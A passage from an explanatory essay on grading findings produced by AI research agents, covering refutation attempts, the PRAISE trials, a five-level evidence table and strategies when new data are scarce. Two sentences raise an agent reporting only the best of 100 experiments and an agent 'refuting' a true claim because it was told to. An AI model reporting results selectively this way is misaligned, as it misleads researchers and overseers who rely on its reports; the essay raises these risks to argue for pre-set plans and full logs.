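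PRAISE supports their argument. Reanalysing PRAISE-1 could not have settled whether the benefit was due to chance, because the pattern really was in the data. Fa and Culjak make a similar point about POPPER, the system that tests hypotheses with e-values. So far, it has tried to refute claims only by analysing existing databases.

Their own demonstration shows a weakness in the standard, though. One of their agents found no link between vitamin D and depression because they had told it to find none. An agent told to refute a claim may seem to succeed even when the claim is true. Whoever commissions the attempt should therefore decide beforehand which results would count against the claim. They can also plant a real effect in simulated data and see how often the agent "refutes" it.

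Treating everything as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it is also too strict for some work. Checking the records was enough to confirm the double counting at Meta. Researchers can't randomly assign people to breathe polluted air for 20 years, but they can look for situations where rival explanations predict different outcomes, such as a factory closing.

Fa and Culjak expect the problem to be short-lived, because they think agents will soon do the experiments themselves in automated laboratories. That is plausible for cells and materials. Automated laboratories will help much less with questions like the one in PRAISE-2, where investigators had to follow patients for years to see who died. An agent with a laboratory could also run 100 experiments and report only the best one, so it would still need a plan and a complete log.

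### What to do with a finding at each level

The rule below combines these points with the checks from earlier sections. No regulator or journal has adopted it, and nobody has tested it.

| Level | Evidence so far | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Untraceable | The log is missing or doesn't match the report | None, until someone repeats the work with full records |
| 2. Lead | The numbers match the log, but the finding doesn't survive correction for the whole search | Choosing what to study next. Any report should call it an idea and give the number of tests. |
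| 3. Candidate | It survives that correction and other reasonable analyses, or passed one test on holdout data, a weaker substitute for new data | Planning a replication, and actions that are cheap and easy to reverse |
| 4. Replicated | It appeared again in new data, under a plan fixed beforehand | Predictions about similar people or cases, and actions that would do little harm if the causal explanation were wrong |
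| 5. Tested against rivals | It also survived an experiment that could have favoured the main rival explanations | Changes to treatment or policy that are costly or hard to reverse |

CDO1 is at level 2, and so is the finding in the invented hospital trial that text reminders work mainly for patients who live far away. The PRAISE-1 subgroup was at level 3. A successful PRAISE-2 would have taken it straight to level 5, because a randomised trial replicates the finding and deals with confounding at the same time.

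The rule doesn't require replication for facts that someone can check directly. It also shouldn't delay a response to signs of serious harm. A hospital can pause a drug because of a level 3 warning if patients have a safe alternative.

When a replication fails, the confidence interval matters more than the p value. If the interval excludes any effect large enough to be useful, as in PRAISE-2, people should drop the finding. If the interval is wide, the finding stays at level 3 and needs a larger study. If an agent finds a subgroup of the new data in which the effect still seems to hold, that is a new finding and starts at level 2.

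A trial to replicate a subgroup claim can enrol only that subgroup, as PRAISE-2 did. This takes far fewer people than testing the difference between subgroups again. Such a trial can show that a treatment works in those patients, but not whether it also works in others.

### When new data are scarce

Researchers in some fields can't collect a second dataset on demand. A disease may have only 50 known patients, and national elections are years apart. Researchers can still look for data that the agent has not used, such as records from another country or an old archive. They can also register a prediction about data that don't exist yet, such as the next round of a health survey, and wait. If neither is possible, they can test a different consequence of the same explanation. For example, if a drug is supposed to work by lowering a certain protein, levels of that protein should fall in patients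 who respond.

Regulators face the same difficulty when a company designs a treatment for one patient or a handful. A conventional second trial may be impossible, so regulators have to rely more on evidence about how the treatment works. *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the draft guidance that the FDA issued in February 2026 on a "plausible mechanism framework" for these individualised therapies.

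A shortage of data can justify acting on a finding at a lower level of the table, but it doesn't move the finding up. Suppose a disease is fatal and has no treatment. If a proposed drug works, it will save 30 of every 100 patients, and if it doesn't, its side effects will kill two of every 100 earlier than the disease would have. Giving the drug does more good than harm on average if the chance that it works is above 2 ÷ (30 + 2), or about 6%. Even a lead might meet that threshold. If an effective treatment already existed, patients would have to give it up to try the new drug, so the required chance would be much higher.

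People who act on such weak evidence should record the outcome for every patient and set a date for reviewing the decision. If there is only enough of the drug for some patients, choosing them at random is fair and also produces the missing comparison.
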